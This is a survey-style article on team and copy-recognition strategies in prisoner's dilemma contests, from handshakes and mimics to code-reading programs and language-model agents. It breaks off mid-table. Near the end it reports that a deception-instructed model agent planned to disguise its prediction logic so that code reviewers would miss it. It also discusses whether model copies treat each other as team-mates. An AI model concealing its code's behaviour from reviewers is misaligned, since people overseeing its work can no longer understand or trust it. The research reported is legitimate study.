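A leader on a straight border is surrounded by five team-mates and three tit-for-tat programs. It scores 898 points, plus 85 for each helper among the five. To advance, it has to outscore the tit-for-tat programs one row behind the front, which have no team members as neighbours and score 1,200 each. It can do this with four helpers, which bring its score to 1,238. With three helpers it scores 1,153 and can only hold its ground, because a tit-for-tat program that touches the team scores at most 1,101.

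If 70 percent of the team are helpers, about one border square in six holds a leader with at least four helpers beside it, so the front keeps moving. Copies of a successful leader replace the helpers next to it, but the program loses nothing because the copies run the same program and have the same chance of becoming helpers.

The result also depends on giving each square to the highest scorer. Averaged over leaders and helpers, a team member on the border scores only about 740 points, while the tit-for-tat programs facing it score at least 900. If squares went to neighbours in proportion to their scores, the team would probably lose squares. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme suits winner-take-all situations. Sacrifice works on this grid, as it did in the 2004 round robin, because only the highest single score counts.

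In a simulation that began with equal numbers of team members and tit-for-tat programs, scattered at random, tit for tat died out after 13 generations. The team also won from a starting share of 20 percent against each of six programs, including grim trigger and tit for two tats. Against tit for tat, the team's numbers fell sharply at first because isolated members had nobody to cooperate with, then recovered once clusters had formed. A cluster needs at least nine members to survive among tit-for-tat programs, but only two among constant defectors.

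Each simulation had only one kind of opponent, and none of the opponents knew the signal. The obvious threat is a variant that gives the signal but never becomes a helper. It would get a leader's score in every generation, while ordinary members do so in about three out of ten, so it should spread within the cluster. A border made up only of leaders would score 898 points per square and could not advance against tit for tat. This variant would be Shalizi's mutant inside the team, and the harm it did would depend on whether clusters without it grew faster than it could spread.

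Murase and Baek (2023) modelled this kind of tension in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, though without leaders or helpers. Their players belong to separate groups and play only within them. They mostly imitate successful members of their own group and occasionally someone from another. Outscoring the others helps a player get imitated within the group, but outsiders are more likely to imitate a group whose members cooperate.

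Some programs, which Murase and Baek call friendly rivals, cooperate fully with their own copies, even after mistakes, and never let an opponent finish ahead in the long run. They need to remember at least two rounds, and they make up fewer than one in two million of the deterministic programs that remember three rounds. Yet when players could remember three rounds, friendly rivals came to dominate populations divided into groups, and cooperation came close to its maximum even when it brought little benefit. They played only a minor part in an unstructured population. A helper, by contrast, is meant to let one opponent finish far ahead.

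### Handshakes in a mixed population

Without a grid or groups, a team has to survive while its members play everyone. Vincent Knight, Marc Harper and two co-authors tested this in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, using 164 programs from the Axelrod-Python library. They ran each of the 13,366 possible pairs through a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a population of fixed size.

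At each step, every member of the population plays all the others. One member, drawn with probability proportional to its total score, produces a copy, which replaces a member drawn at random. There is no mutation, so one of the two programs eventually takes over the whole population. The chance that a given program does so is its fixation probability. If both programs always scored the same, a single newcomer in a population of N would take over with probability 1/N.

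For programs that don't make random choices, the newcomer's chance can be calculated exactly. Let f_j be a newcomer's score when there are j newcomers, and g_j the score of a resident at the same point. The chance that a single newcomer takes over is

1 / (1 + Σ (g_1 × … × g_k)/(f_1 × … × f_k)), summed over k from 1 to N − 1.

Knight, Harper and colleagues estimated these chances by simulation for every population size N from 2 to 14. They started each pair of strategies with a single newcomer, with equal or nearly equal numbers, or with a single resident. A strategy is a good invader if it often takes over from one copy, and a good resister if it rarely loses the population to one newcomer.

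The field included programs that earlier researchers had trained by automated search to score as many points as possible against a variety of opponents. Knight, Harper and colleagues instead trained three programs to take over a population after starting with half its places, and measured success against 150 opponents. They trained TF1 in populations of 12 and TF2 in populations of 10, both without noise, and TF3 in populations of 8 with 1 percent noise. The table shows how these and some other programs ranked among all 164 when the population size was 14.

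| Program | Origin | Rank as invader | Rank as resister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved FSM 16 | Trained for points | 1 | Below 16 |
| TF3 | Trained to take over | 16 | 13 |
| Collective Strategy | Handwritten, with a handshake | 23 | 1 |
| TF2 | Trained to take over | 30 | 3 |
| TF1 | Trained to take over | 46 | 2 |
| Handshake | Handwritten, with a handshake | 49 | 6 |
| Constant defector | Handwritten | 101 | 102 |

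The best invaders had been trained to score points. Starting from a single copy, Evolved FSM 16 took over the population 21 percent of the time on average, three times the 7.1 percent expected by chance. The three strategies that best resisted invasion all used handshakes. A lone newcomer displaced the Collective Strategy in only 0.16 percent of cases, TF1 in 0.27 percent and TF2 in 0.51 percent, compared with about 4 percent for TF3, which has no handshake.

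The handshakes of TF1 and TF2 emerged from training without anyone programming them. Training began with finite-state machines, which are sets of numbered states with a move and a next state for every reply. It altered the machines at random over fewer than 50 generations, keeping the ones that did best. TF1 opens with C, C, D and cooperates with opponents that do the same, unless they defect later. TF2 plays C, D, D against its own copies and then settles into cooperation. An attempt to reproduce the Collective Strategy by training also produced a program with the handshake D, C.

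Knight, Harper and colleagues attribute the handshakes to the training goal, because machines trained for points didn't develop any. This is plausible, since a program that starts with half the population often meets its own copies and benefits from recognising them. But TF3 trained for the same goal as the machines with handshakes and didn't develop one, so the goal can't be the whole cause.

Successful invaders and resisters differ because they meet different opponents. A lone invader has no copies to signal to, so it has to score well against the residents, and most of the best invaders never defect first. Residents mostly meet their own copies, so an opening that loses points does them little harm as long as it lets them refuse to cooperate with newcomers.

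This refusal makes signallers hard to displace, because it shuts out friendly newcomers as well as hostile ones. By the 200-round scores given earlier, a single tit-for-tat program that enters a population of 13 careful signallers earns 201 points from each of them, while they earn 598 from one another. By the formula above, it takes over with a probability of about 0.5 percent. A lone signaller has almost the same chance in a population of tit for tat, so neither resists the other better. But a nice newcomer scores 600 against tit for tat, exactly as the residents do, and can take over by luck 7.1 percent of the time.

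Results from a population of two are misleading. The Collective Strategy ranked first and constant defection second, because each player's only opponent is the rival program, so a defector never plays its own copy. In populations of 14, constant defection fell to about 100th place on both measures.

No program in the study fully combined the two strengths. Knight, Harper and colleagues suggest that a program might do so by cooperating widely while it is rare and switching to a handshake once it is common, but their programs could not detect how common they were. The researchers also left higher noise levels, spatial structure and mutation for later work. The lack of mutation matters most for teams, because it prevented mimics from arising during a run.

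### The Darwin Game

Mimics decided the outcome of an evolutionary contest held in 2001 in a college class on rational choice. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the students, described it from memory in a series of blog posts in 2017. About 30 students each described a program, and their professor coded it. In every turn of a match, each program picked a number between 0 and 5 and earned that many points if the two picks totaled no more than 5. If the total was higher, neither earned anything. Two programs that cooperated could take turns playing 2 and 3, which gave each an average of 2.5 points per turn.

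Each student began with 100 copies of a program in a common pool, and the organiser paired the copies at random for matches of 102 turns. A program's share of all the points then became its share of the pool in the next round. This went on for 200 rounds. A program knew nothing about its opponent except the moves it made in their match, so members of a team had to signal through their moves to recognise one another.

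One student, David, used the class mailing list to recruit a team. According to *The Darwin Pregame*, the members agreed to open with 2, 0, 2 and to cooperate with anyone who did the same. Against everyone else they would play 3 every turn, so an opponent could only accept 2 or get nothing. They expected to wipe out the other programs and share the victory.

Three members, including David, entered mimics, programs that gave the signal and cooperated with the team but also cooperated with outsiders. After the first round the mimics had grown from 100 copies to about 130, while the loyal members had fallen to about 98. Mowshowitz's program, which didn't signal and tried to cooperate with everyone, had about 109. The loyal members died out, slowly at first and then faster. Eventually only the three mimics and Mowshowitz's program remained, and his share was shrinking when the game ended.

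A careful signaller would not have caught these mimics, because they treated fellow members exactly as promised and broke the agreement only in matches against outsiders, which no other member could see. Loyal members gave up points by fighting outsiders, and every member benefited as the outsiders weakened. A mimic got that benefit without giving up any points by fighting. Retaliation protects a team from members that exploit their teammates when they play them, but not from members that leave the fighting to others.

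Mowshowitz thinks the team was close to success and that about two more loyal members would have let it grow until it eliminated everyone who didn't signal. A better signal might also have helped. Members that opened with 2, 0, 2 earned 4 points from one another in three turns instead of the 7.5 available, and the 0 let an outsider score whatever number it played. If members had played 5 instead of 0 in the second turn, they would still have earned 4 points from one another, and outsiders would have scored nothing on that turn.

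The outcome also depended on how outsiders responded to the constant 3s. An outsider that gave in and played 2 earned more than one that fought back, but it gave the team 3 points a turn. A reader commenting on *The Darwin Pregame* calculated that a team of loyal members making up 28 percent of the pool would win if 31 percent of the pool gave in and 41 percent fought back. The team would lose if 30 percent gave in and 42 percent fought back.

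This was a single contest, and Mowshowitz's figures are recollections from 16 years later. It does show that a team assembled from several people's programs depends on each person submitting what they promised. The Moran study could not have revealed this weakness, because in that study every copy of a program followed the same rule. Mowshowitz's posts inspired a rerun, *The Darwin Game* (2020), in which some programs could read others' code.

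### Recognition through coordinated moves

Programs can also come to treat one another as allies without a prearranged sequence. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule called CORE, which tracks how consistently two players have acted alike using a count that starts at zero. The count goes up by one when both make the same move, including when both defect, and down by one when their moves differ. CORE defects until the count reaches a threshold, then cooperates. If the opponent defects while CORE is cooperating, the count returns to zero.

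Two CORE players with a threshold of 5 defect together for five rounds and cooperate from the sixth. The joint defections act as a handshake, but the players don't need identical rules. If their thresholds are 3 and 5, the player with the lower threshold cooperates too early, in round 4, and resets its count, while the other's count falls only from 3 to 2. After three more joint defections, both reach their thresholds, and they cooperate from round 8.

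Zhang, Lin and colleagues use a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that its opponent gains a larger amount b. A constant defector that meets CORE gets b once in every cycle of θ + 1 rounds, when CORE reaches its threshold θ and tries to cooperate. The defector therefore averages b/(θ + 1) a round, while two CORE players each earn b − c. The defector does no better than they do if θ is at least c/(b − c). Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that under this condition no other strategy does better against CORE than CORE itself does.

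If cooperation has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 1.2, for example, the threshold has to be at least 5. In simulations with those payoffs, populations that could use any deterministic rule based on the last two rounds cooperated little. Adding CORE with a threshold of 8 or more raised cooperation sharply, although it was one rule among more than 65,000. CORE also did better than over 200 programs from the Axelrod-Python library when the benefit was at least 1.4 times the cost. In direct contests, it does slightly worse than CURE, a rule that forgives as long as the opponent hasn't defected much more often than CURE itself has. But unconditional cooperators can spread unnoticed among CURE players, and CORE then exploits those cooperators.

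### More than two players

CORE's main results concern pairs, as do all the tournaments described so far. In a larger group that plays one shared game, a player can't cooperate with one member and defect against another, because every move affects everyone. Suppose five people can each pay 1 point into a fund that triples the money and divides it equally. If all pay, each gains 2. If one stops, that person gains 2.4 and the others 1.4. If a second person stops paying to punish the first, the first gains 0.6 points less, but so does each of the three who are still paying.

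The usual team strategy fails here for the same reason, since members can't limit their cooperation to one another when outsiders share the benefits. One alternative is to make everyone's cooperation depend on how the whole group has behaved. In *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024) analysed a family of such rules, called all-or-none. A player cooperates only if, in each of the last K rounds, the whole group cooperated or the whole group defected.

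A single mistake in a group that follows the rule makes everyone defect for at least K rounds. If each player errs with probability e, a group of N cooperates at a rate of

e + (1 − 2e)[(1 − e)^N + e^N]^K.

The expression in square brackets is the chance that N players who intend the same move either all carry it out correctly or all get it wrong. At an error rate of 1 percent, the formula gives these rates of cooperation.

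| Group size | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 94% | 90% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 81% | 60% |
| 50 | 60% | 37% | 9% |

A larger K gives better protection against defectors, since they can exploit the group less often, but it makes cooperation too hard to sustain in a large group. Zhang, Wu and Wang therefore added some tolerance. After a group has acted alike for K rounds and then t more, its members keep cooperating despite one mismatched round. They must then act alike for another t rounds before they will overlook a second. By their formula, this tolerance raises cooperation from 60 to 79 percent in a group of ten with K and t both equal to 5. With t equal to 1, cooperation reaches 93 percent, though a defector that knew the rule could exploit such quick forgiveness. The tolerant rule beat its rivals in evolutionary contests that used the two-player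 game, so how well it would spread in larger groups remains open.

Some members of a group can also act together as an alliance. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (2014) extends zero-determinant strategies to groups. A player using such a strategy fixes a linear relation between their own long-run payoff and those of the others, whatever the others do. A lone player in a large group has few such strategies, but *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) notes that alliances can overcome this limit. It also cites evolutionary work in which large-scale cooperation could last only if players formed alliances.

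An alliance's effect on the rest of the group depends on the strategy its members choose. An extortionate alliance outscores the rest of the group, and a larger one can impose more unequal terms. Fair alliances reduce inequality within the group, while generous ones raise its welfare. Members of a generous alliance coordinate as closely as members of an extortionate one, but outsiders also gain from it.

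## Programs that read each other's code

In the tournaments described so far, programs could identify one another only by their moves. Signalling this way loses points and takes up part of the match, and outsiders can copy the signal. If each program can read its opponent's source code before it moves, team-mates can recognise each other without a signal, even in a single-round game.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

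The simplest program of this kind cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz presented it in 2004 as part of a general theory. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). If the rules don't give a program access to its own code, the programmer can write it as a quine, a program that reproduces its own text.

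Tennenholtz studied program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs' code and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, where no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. They cooperate and get 3 points each. If you replaced your CliqueBot with any other program, the texts would no longer match, the other CliqueBot would defect, and you would get at most 1 point. Defecting scores more in the ordinary one-round game because your choice can't affect your opponent's, but in a program game it can, because your opponent's program reads yours. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since no program can score more than 1 point against one that always defects.

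CliqueBot also rules out mimics, because a program with exactly the same text must follow the same rule. It prevents team members from secretly submitting a program other than the one they promised, as three students did in the Darwin Game of 2001.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects if the other program's text differs at all. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. Two programs that differ only in such a note behave identically towards everyone else but defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of these programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but programmers would have to agree on the list beforehand.

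### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that decides whether to cooperate by looking for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proof has to follow from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. These axioms can express facts about programs because logicians can encode programs as numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

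Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This outcome is less obvious because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require a proof about the other's search for a proof, and so on. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule.

Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. A system usually can't prove this kind of conditional for an arbitrary statement. To prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2", for example, it would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't do. But the conditional for P follows directly from FairBot's code, because FairBot cooperates whenever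 a proof of P exists. P is therefore provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

The theorem itself has a short proof:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P".
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combined with L, this proves P.
3. So if L is provable, P is provable too. By FairBot's code, P is then true.
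4. Steps 2 and 3 have therefore shown that if L is provable, then P. That is what L means, so L now has a proof, and by step 2 P has one as well.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents the same argument as a check that FairBots can cooperate. This check has to come before asking whether anyone would gain by switching to another program.

The argument also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does. A proof of A makes the second cooperate, and a proof of B makes the first cooperate, so if "A and B" is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem then proves "A and B". FairBots written in different programming languages can therefore cooperate, as can some that rely on different axioms.

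The outcome does depend on which move requires the proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also examines CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, although their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The reasoning for FairBot applies with cooperation and defection swapped, so each CupodBot proves that the other will defect.

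Duclaux and colleagues solved, for their own proof system, the open problem of what happens when FairBot plays CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues also verified their results with Lean, a proof-checking program.

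### What proofs require

FairBot as defined isn't a working program, because no procedure can decide in every case whether a proof exists. A real version has to stop searching at some proof length, such as a million characters. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which shows that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Running them is impractical, because even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 10^30 texts of 100 characters to check. Duclaux and colleagues therefore worked out the programs' behaviour without running them.

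The opponent's code must also be simple enough to prove things about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such proofs may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is a large neural network.

FairBot also misses some points because it cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, when it could safely defect against them. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. Two PrudentBots cooperate with each other, as do a PrudentBot and a FairBot.

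The second test needs an extra axiom. FairBot defects against a constant defector because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. PrudentBot can't prove that this search fails without assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which the axioms of Peano arithmetic can't prove themselves. When proof searches are limited, proving that another program's search fails may take a longer proof than the search allows. Some of the outcomes Duclaux and colleagues studied depend on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be.

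### Cooperating by simulation

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the resulting move. This fails when two such programs meet, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever moves. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this loop. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

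When two of these programs meet, each usually simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating, so the chain ends after 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the move of the program it simulated, so both submitted programs always cooperate.

For this to be an equilibrium, ε must be small enough that nobody gains by defecting. Suppose you submit a program that cooperates with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p, and with the usual payoffs your average is

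1 + 4q − p − pq.

You get 3 points if p is 1, and no other p gets you more as long as ε is at most one third. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of two thirds, but for a game in which defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5.

The method only requires running the opponent's code, not understanding it, so it can be used with neural networks. But a constant defector can still exploit it slightly, because it cooperates with probability ε even against defectors. The defector averages 1 + 4ε points, or 1.2 if ε is 0.05. A smaller ε reduces this exploitation but makes the simulations longer.

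Oesterheld also asked whether programs built on these different ideas would cooperate with one another. The table shows the move each row program makes against each column program. The move shown for PrudentBot against the simulator is correct if PrudentBot's second test allows for the simulator's small chance of cooperating with a constant defector.

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Simulator | Always cooperates | Always defects |
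|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot | D | C | C | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot | D | C | C | C | D | D |
| Simulator | D, rarely C | C | C | C | C | D, rarely C |

Another use of Löb's theorem shows that FairBot and the simulator cooperate. If FairBot can prove that the simulator will cooperate, it cooperates, and the simulator then does so as well. Programs that use any of these three methods can therefore cooperate even if their authors haven't agreed on a shared text. They don't form a closed team, however, because they cooperate with any program that passes their test. CliqueBot defects even against these programs.

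### Seeing only part of the code

Real programs may not know each other's full source code. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. A program cooperates if the probability that it faces an opponent it would be willing to cooperate with reaches a threshold, which they call its caution. They measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes.

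They tested eight programs in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. With full transparency, every population they simulated ended in complete cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. In most cases a length-limited FairBot survived alongside unconditional cooperators and a version of tit for tat. With partial transparency, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When the information was about the programs' behaviour and the caution was 0.8, every equilibrium produced mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, cooperation needed a transparency of only 0.14, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

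The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on the assumption used for outcomes that the open problem about proof length leaves undecided. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result about when partial information is useless. If every player can change what a program does without changing what the opponent sees of it, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Cooperation isn't stable because a player could replace a cooperative program with one that looks the same but defects, as a mimic does. A program tested on sample inputs can still behave differently on all other inputs, so testing deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real game.

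### More than two players

CliqueBot extends easily to larger groups. In the five-person fund described earlier, each player could submit a program that contributes only if all five programs are identical. If all five players did this, each would gain 2 points. Anyone who switched to a program that didn't contribute would cause the others to stop contributing and would gain nothing.

But a single outsider, or one misplaced space in a member's code, now ends cooperation for everyone. If the group tolerated one program that didn't match, a member could switch to a non-matching program that contributes nothing and gain 2.4 points while the other four kept contributing. In a round robin of two-player matches, by contrast, a mismatch affects only the matches in which it occurs.

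Simulation has a different problem when there are more than two players. In a three-player game, each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates the two others. Each run therefore starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, and the number of simulations tends to grow without end if ε is less than one half. With ten players, ε would have to be at least 8/9 to prevent this, so the programs would mostly cooperate with anybody.

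Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which it isn't enough for a program to simulate one opponent chosen at random. Players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can transfer 3 points from one of them to the other. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may have defected first or may have been punishing player 3 for an earlier defection, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

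Their solution gives all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The programs use it to agree on how deep the simulations go, as if they were all at the same round of an imaginary repeated game. Each program simulates everyone's moves in the earlier rounds, checks who defected first, and responds. At round zero it moves without simulating anyone, so the process always ends.

Simulation can still take a lot of computation. If no program stores the results of earlier simulations, a three-player game ten rounds deep requires 4^10, or about a million, runs for each program. Cooper and colleagues show that, without shared random numbers, simulation can't produce every outcome that comparing texts can. It still works in games like their example, where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's move.

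### Unequal roles

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support a wide range of payoffs for any number of players. The payoffs must be achievable when players choose their moves independently, perhaps at random, and each player must get at least what they could secure if all the others turned against them. The programs specify what everyone should do and punish anyone whose code differs. Cooper and colleagues' programs, which simulate each other, can achieve nearly the same range if they share random numbers, as well as some outcomes that require players to coordinate their random choices.

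Programs that read each other's code can sustain unequal roles, but not complete sacrifice. In the prisoner's dilemma, any player can secure at least 1 point by defecting, so neither will accept a lower average. The most unequal division they can sustain is for one program to always cooperate while the other cooperates a third of the time. The first then averages 1 point and the second 4.33. A Southampton helper scores 0 against its leader after the signal, so a player who wanted the helper itself to score points would replace it with a defector.

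An author who owns both programs and wants only the leader to win has no such reason to replace the helper. If programs could read each other's code, the helper could compare its opponent's code with the leader's, and an outsider could no longer get help just by imitating the leader's moves. An outsider could still get help by entering an exact copy of the leader, so the leader's code would have to stay secret until entries closed. Copying a CliqueBot doesn't harm the other CliqueBots, because the copy cooperates with them.

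A leader gains most by defecting against a helper that cooperates anyway. FairBot and PrudentBot don't use this kind of help, because they reward opponents that cooperate with them.

### Two contests with readable code

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament on the web forum LessWrong in which programs could read each other's code. Each program played one round against every other and had ten seconds to choose a move. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent was scored as if that program had defected. Each person could contribute to only one entry, and entrants could not copy one another's code, which ruled out groups of identical programs.

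Some of the 21 entries tried to analyse their opponents in intricate ways, but the top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

Luck had a large effect on the scores, because many programs moved at random and each pair met only once. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. One participant later ran the tournament another 100 times, which gave a fairer ranking.

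| Entrant | Original score | Average of 100 runs | Rank by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | 1 |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | 2 |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | 3 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | 6 |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | 7 |

The random programs no longer filled the top places, but the programs that read code hadn't clearly beaten simple ones. According to one participant's analysis, selbram's entry never cooperated. Constant defection does well when few opponents can both recognise it and reward a better strategy.

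Several practical problems kept them from doing so. Simulating an opponent that moves at random yields one possible move, which may differ from its move in the real match. One entrant's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran code. Another participant thought that the ambitious entrants had prepared to outwit each other and neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field. These problems are consistent with the theory, which shows that when two suitable programs play each other, neither side gains by switching programs. It doesn't show that such programs will do well against whatever other people submit.

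While the contest was being planned, one participant suggested a looser version of CliqueBot. It would cooperate with any program whose first 117 characters matched its own and play however its author liked against the rest. Members could then recognise each other and still compete in how they played outsiders. Another participant objected that code further down could change what the opening did, for example by redefining "true" as "false". A mimic could therefore pass the test and still defect.

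In the Darwin Game that the LessWrong member lsusr ran in 2020, entrants tried to form a team around shared code and agreed to build a "clone army". Sharing code conflicts with trying to win an evolutionary contest that has a single winner, because members who submit identical programs can't expect to beat one another. If each member adds private code, the team's check must ensure that this code can't override the shared code, which is much harder than comparing two texts.

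### Language models as programmers

Writing programs that interpret other programs took more effort than most entrants in 2013 were willing to put in, but language models can now do much of that work. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understood the code of strategies. They gave the models 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated.

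OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It answered correctly for 88 percent of the strategies when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and for 84 percent when they replaced all the names with meaningless ones. Models did worse on strategies that made random choices. These models are more than a year old, so the figures may understate what current ones can do. The test is fairly undemanding, because tit for tat and an unconditional cooperator both pass, as would a program that started defecting in round 11.

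In the main experiment, two agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. They played ten matches and could rewrite their programs between matches after seeing the opponent's previous code. During a match, each program could also read the opponent's current code. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing in two games:

- In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each match lasted ten rounds.
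- In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but taking a coin of the opponent's colour costs the opponent 2 points.

Agents were instructed to pursue one of three aims: to maximise their score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so with deception where it helped. All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents, which the others exploited only moderately. Deceptive agents didn't clearly outscore their opponents. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move and told the programmer to disguise this as a simple rule, so that anyone reading the code would miss it.

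The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. The agents still studied the opponent's code between matches, and their new programs usually responded to it, but during play the programs relied mainly on past moves. Reciprocity makes code reading less necessary when a match has several rounds, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether models could cooperate in a single round.

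Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive type, depending on their initial mix of types.

A smaller experiment came closer to CliqueBot. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents, which could not consult each other, to write programs that would cooperate with opponents whose code was similar to their own. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated on 85.5 percent of moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

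This shows that separately written programs could cooperate despite differences in their code. They may not have recognised each other, though, because the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, which would produce much the same record. A test of recognition would need opponents that also reciprocated but had unrelated code, to see whether the programs treated them differently. All the experiments had two players, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether two agents in a larger game would join forces against a third.

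## Teams and copies among language-model agents

The programmers of a tournament team agree on its signal and roles before play begins. Agents that run on large language models usually have no such agreement, but many run on the same few models, so an agent will often meet a copy of itself. Copies might cooperate because they treat one another as team-mates, or because they cooperate with everyone they meet. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the models treat strangers.

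### How models play against strangers

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, worked out the strategies of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model for its move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and repeated every question 50 times. They used Axelrod's payoffs, but in the prompt they called the moves L and R and avoided the usual language of the prisoner's dilemma.

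Four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini did so 41 times out of 50. All five kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. They differed mainly in how they reacted to defection. GPT-4o played grim trigger, while Claude retaliated once and then tried to cooperate again. Llama cooperated 13 times out of 50 right after its opponent had exploited it.

The models also played ten-round matches in all 15 possible pairings, including each model against its own copy. When the prompt gave ten rounds as a minimum, every model cooperated in every round. When the prompt gave ten as the exact number, only GPT-5 changed its play, defecting in the last round of each match. In these matches, each model played the same way against its own copy as against the other models.

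One extra sentence in the prompt could end this cooperation. Adding "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect constantly, except that two of them did not always defect in the first round. "Maximize your own number of points" had almost the same effect on three of the five, even though the original prompt already defined the reward as the total number of points.

The layout of a prompt can change how often an agent cooperates. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had GPT-5.2 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times with each version of a prompt that described the agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. The versions had the same content, but one was a paragraph, one a bulleted list and one a table. Cooperation rates for two of them differed by 76 percentage points.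 The same change moved another model's rate by only 1 point, so a result that is stable across layouts for one model may not be for another.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write whole strategies, which then played as code in matches of 1,000 rounds. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. The table shows how often the strategies cooperated when the prompt was a plain request and there was no noise.

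| Model | Aggressive against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
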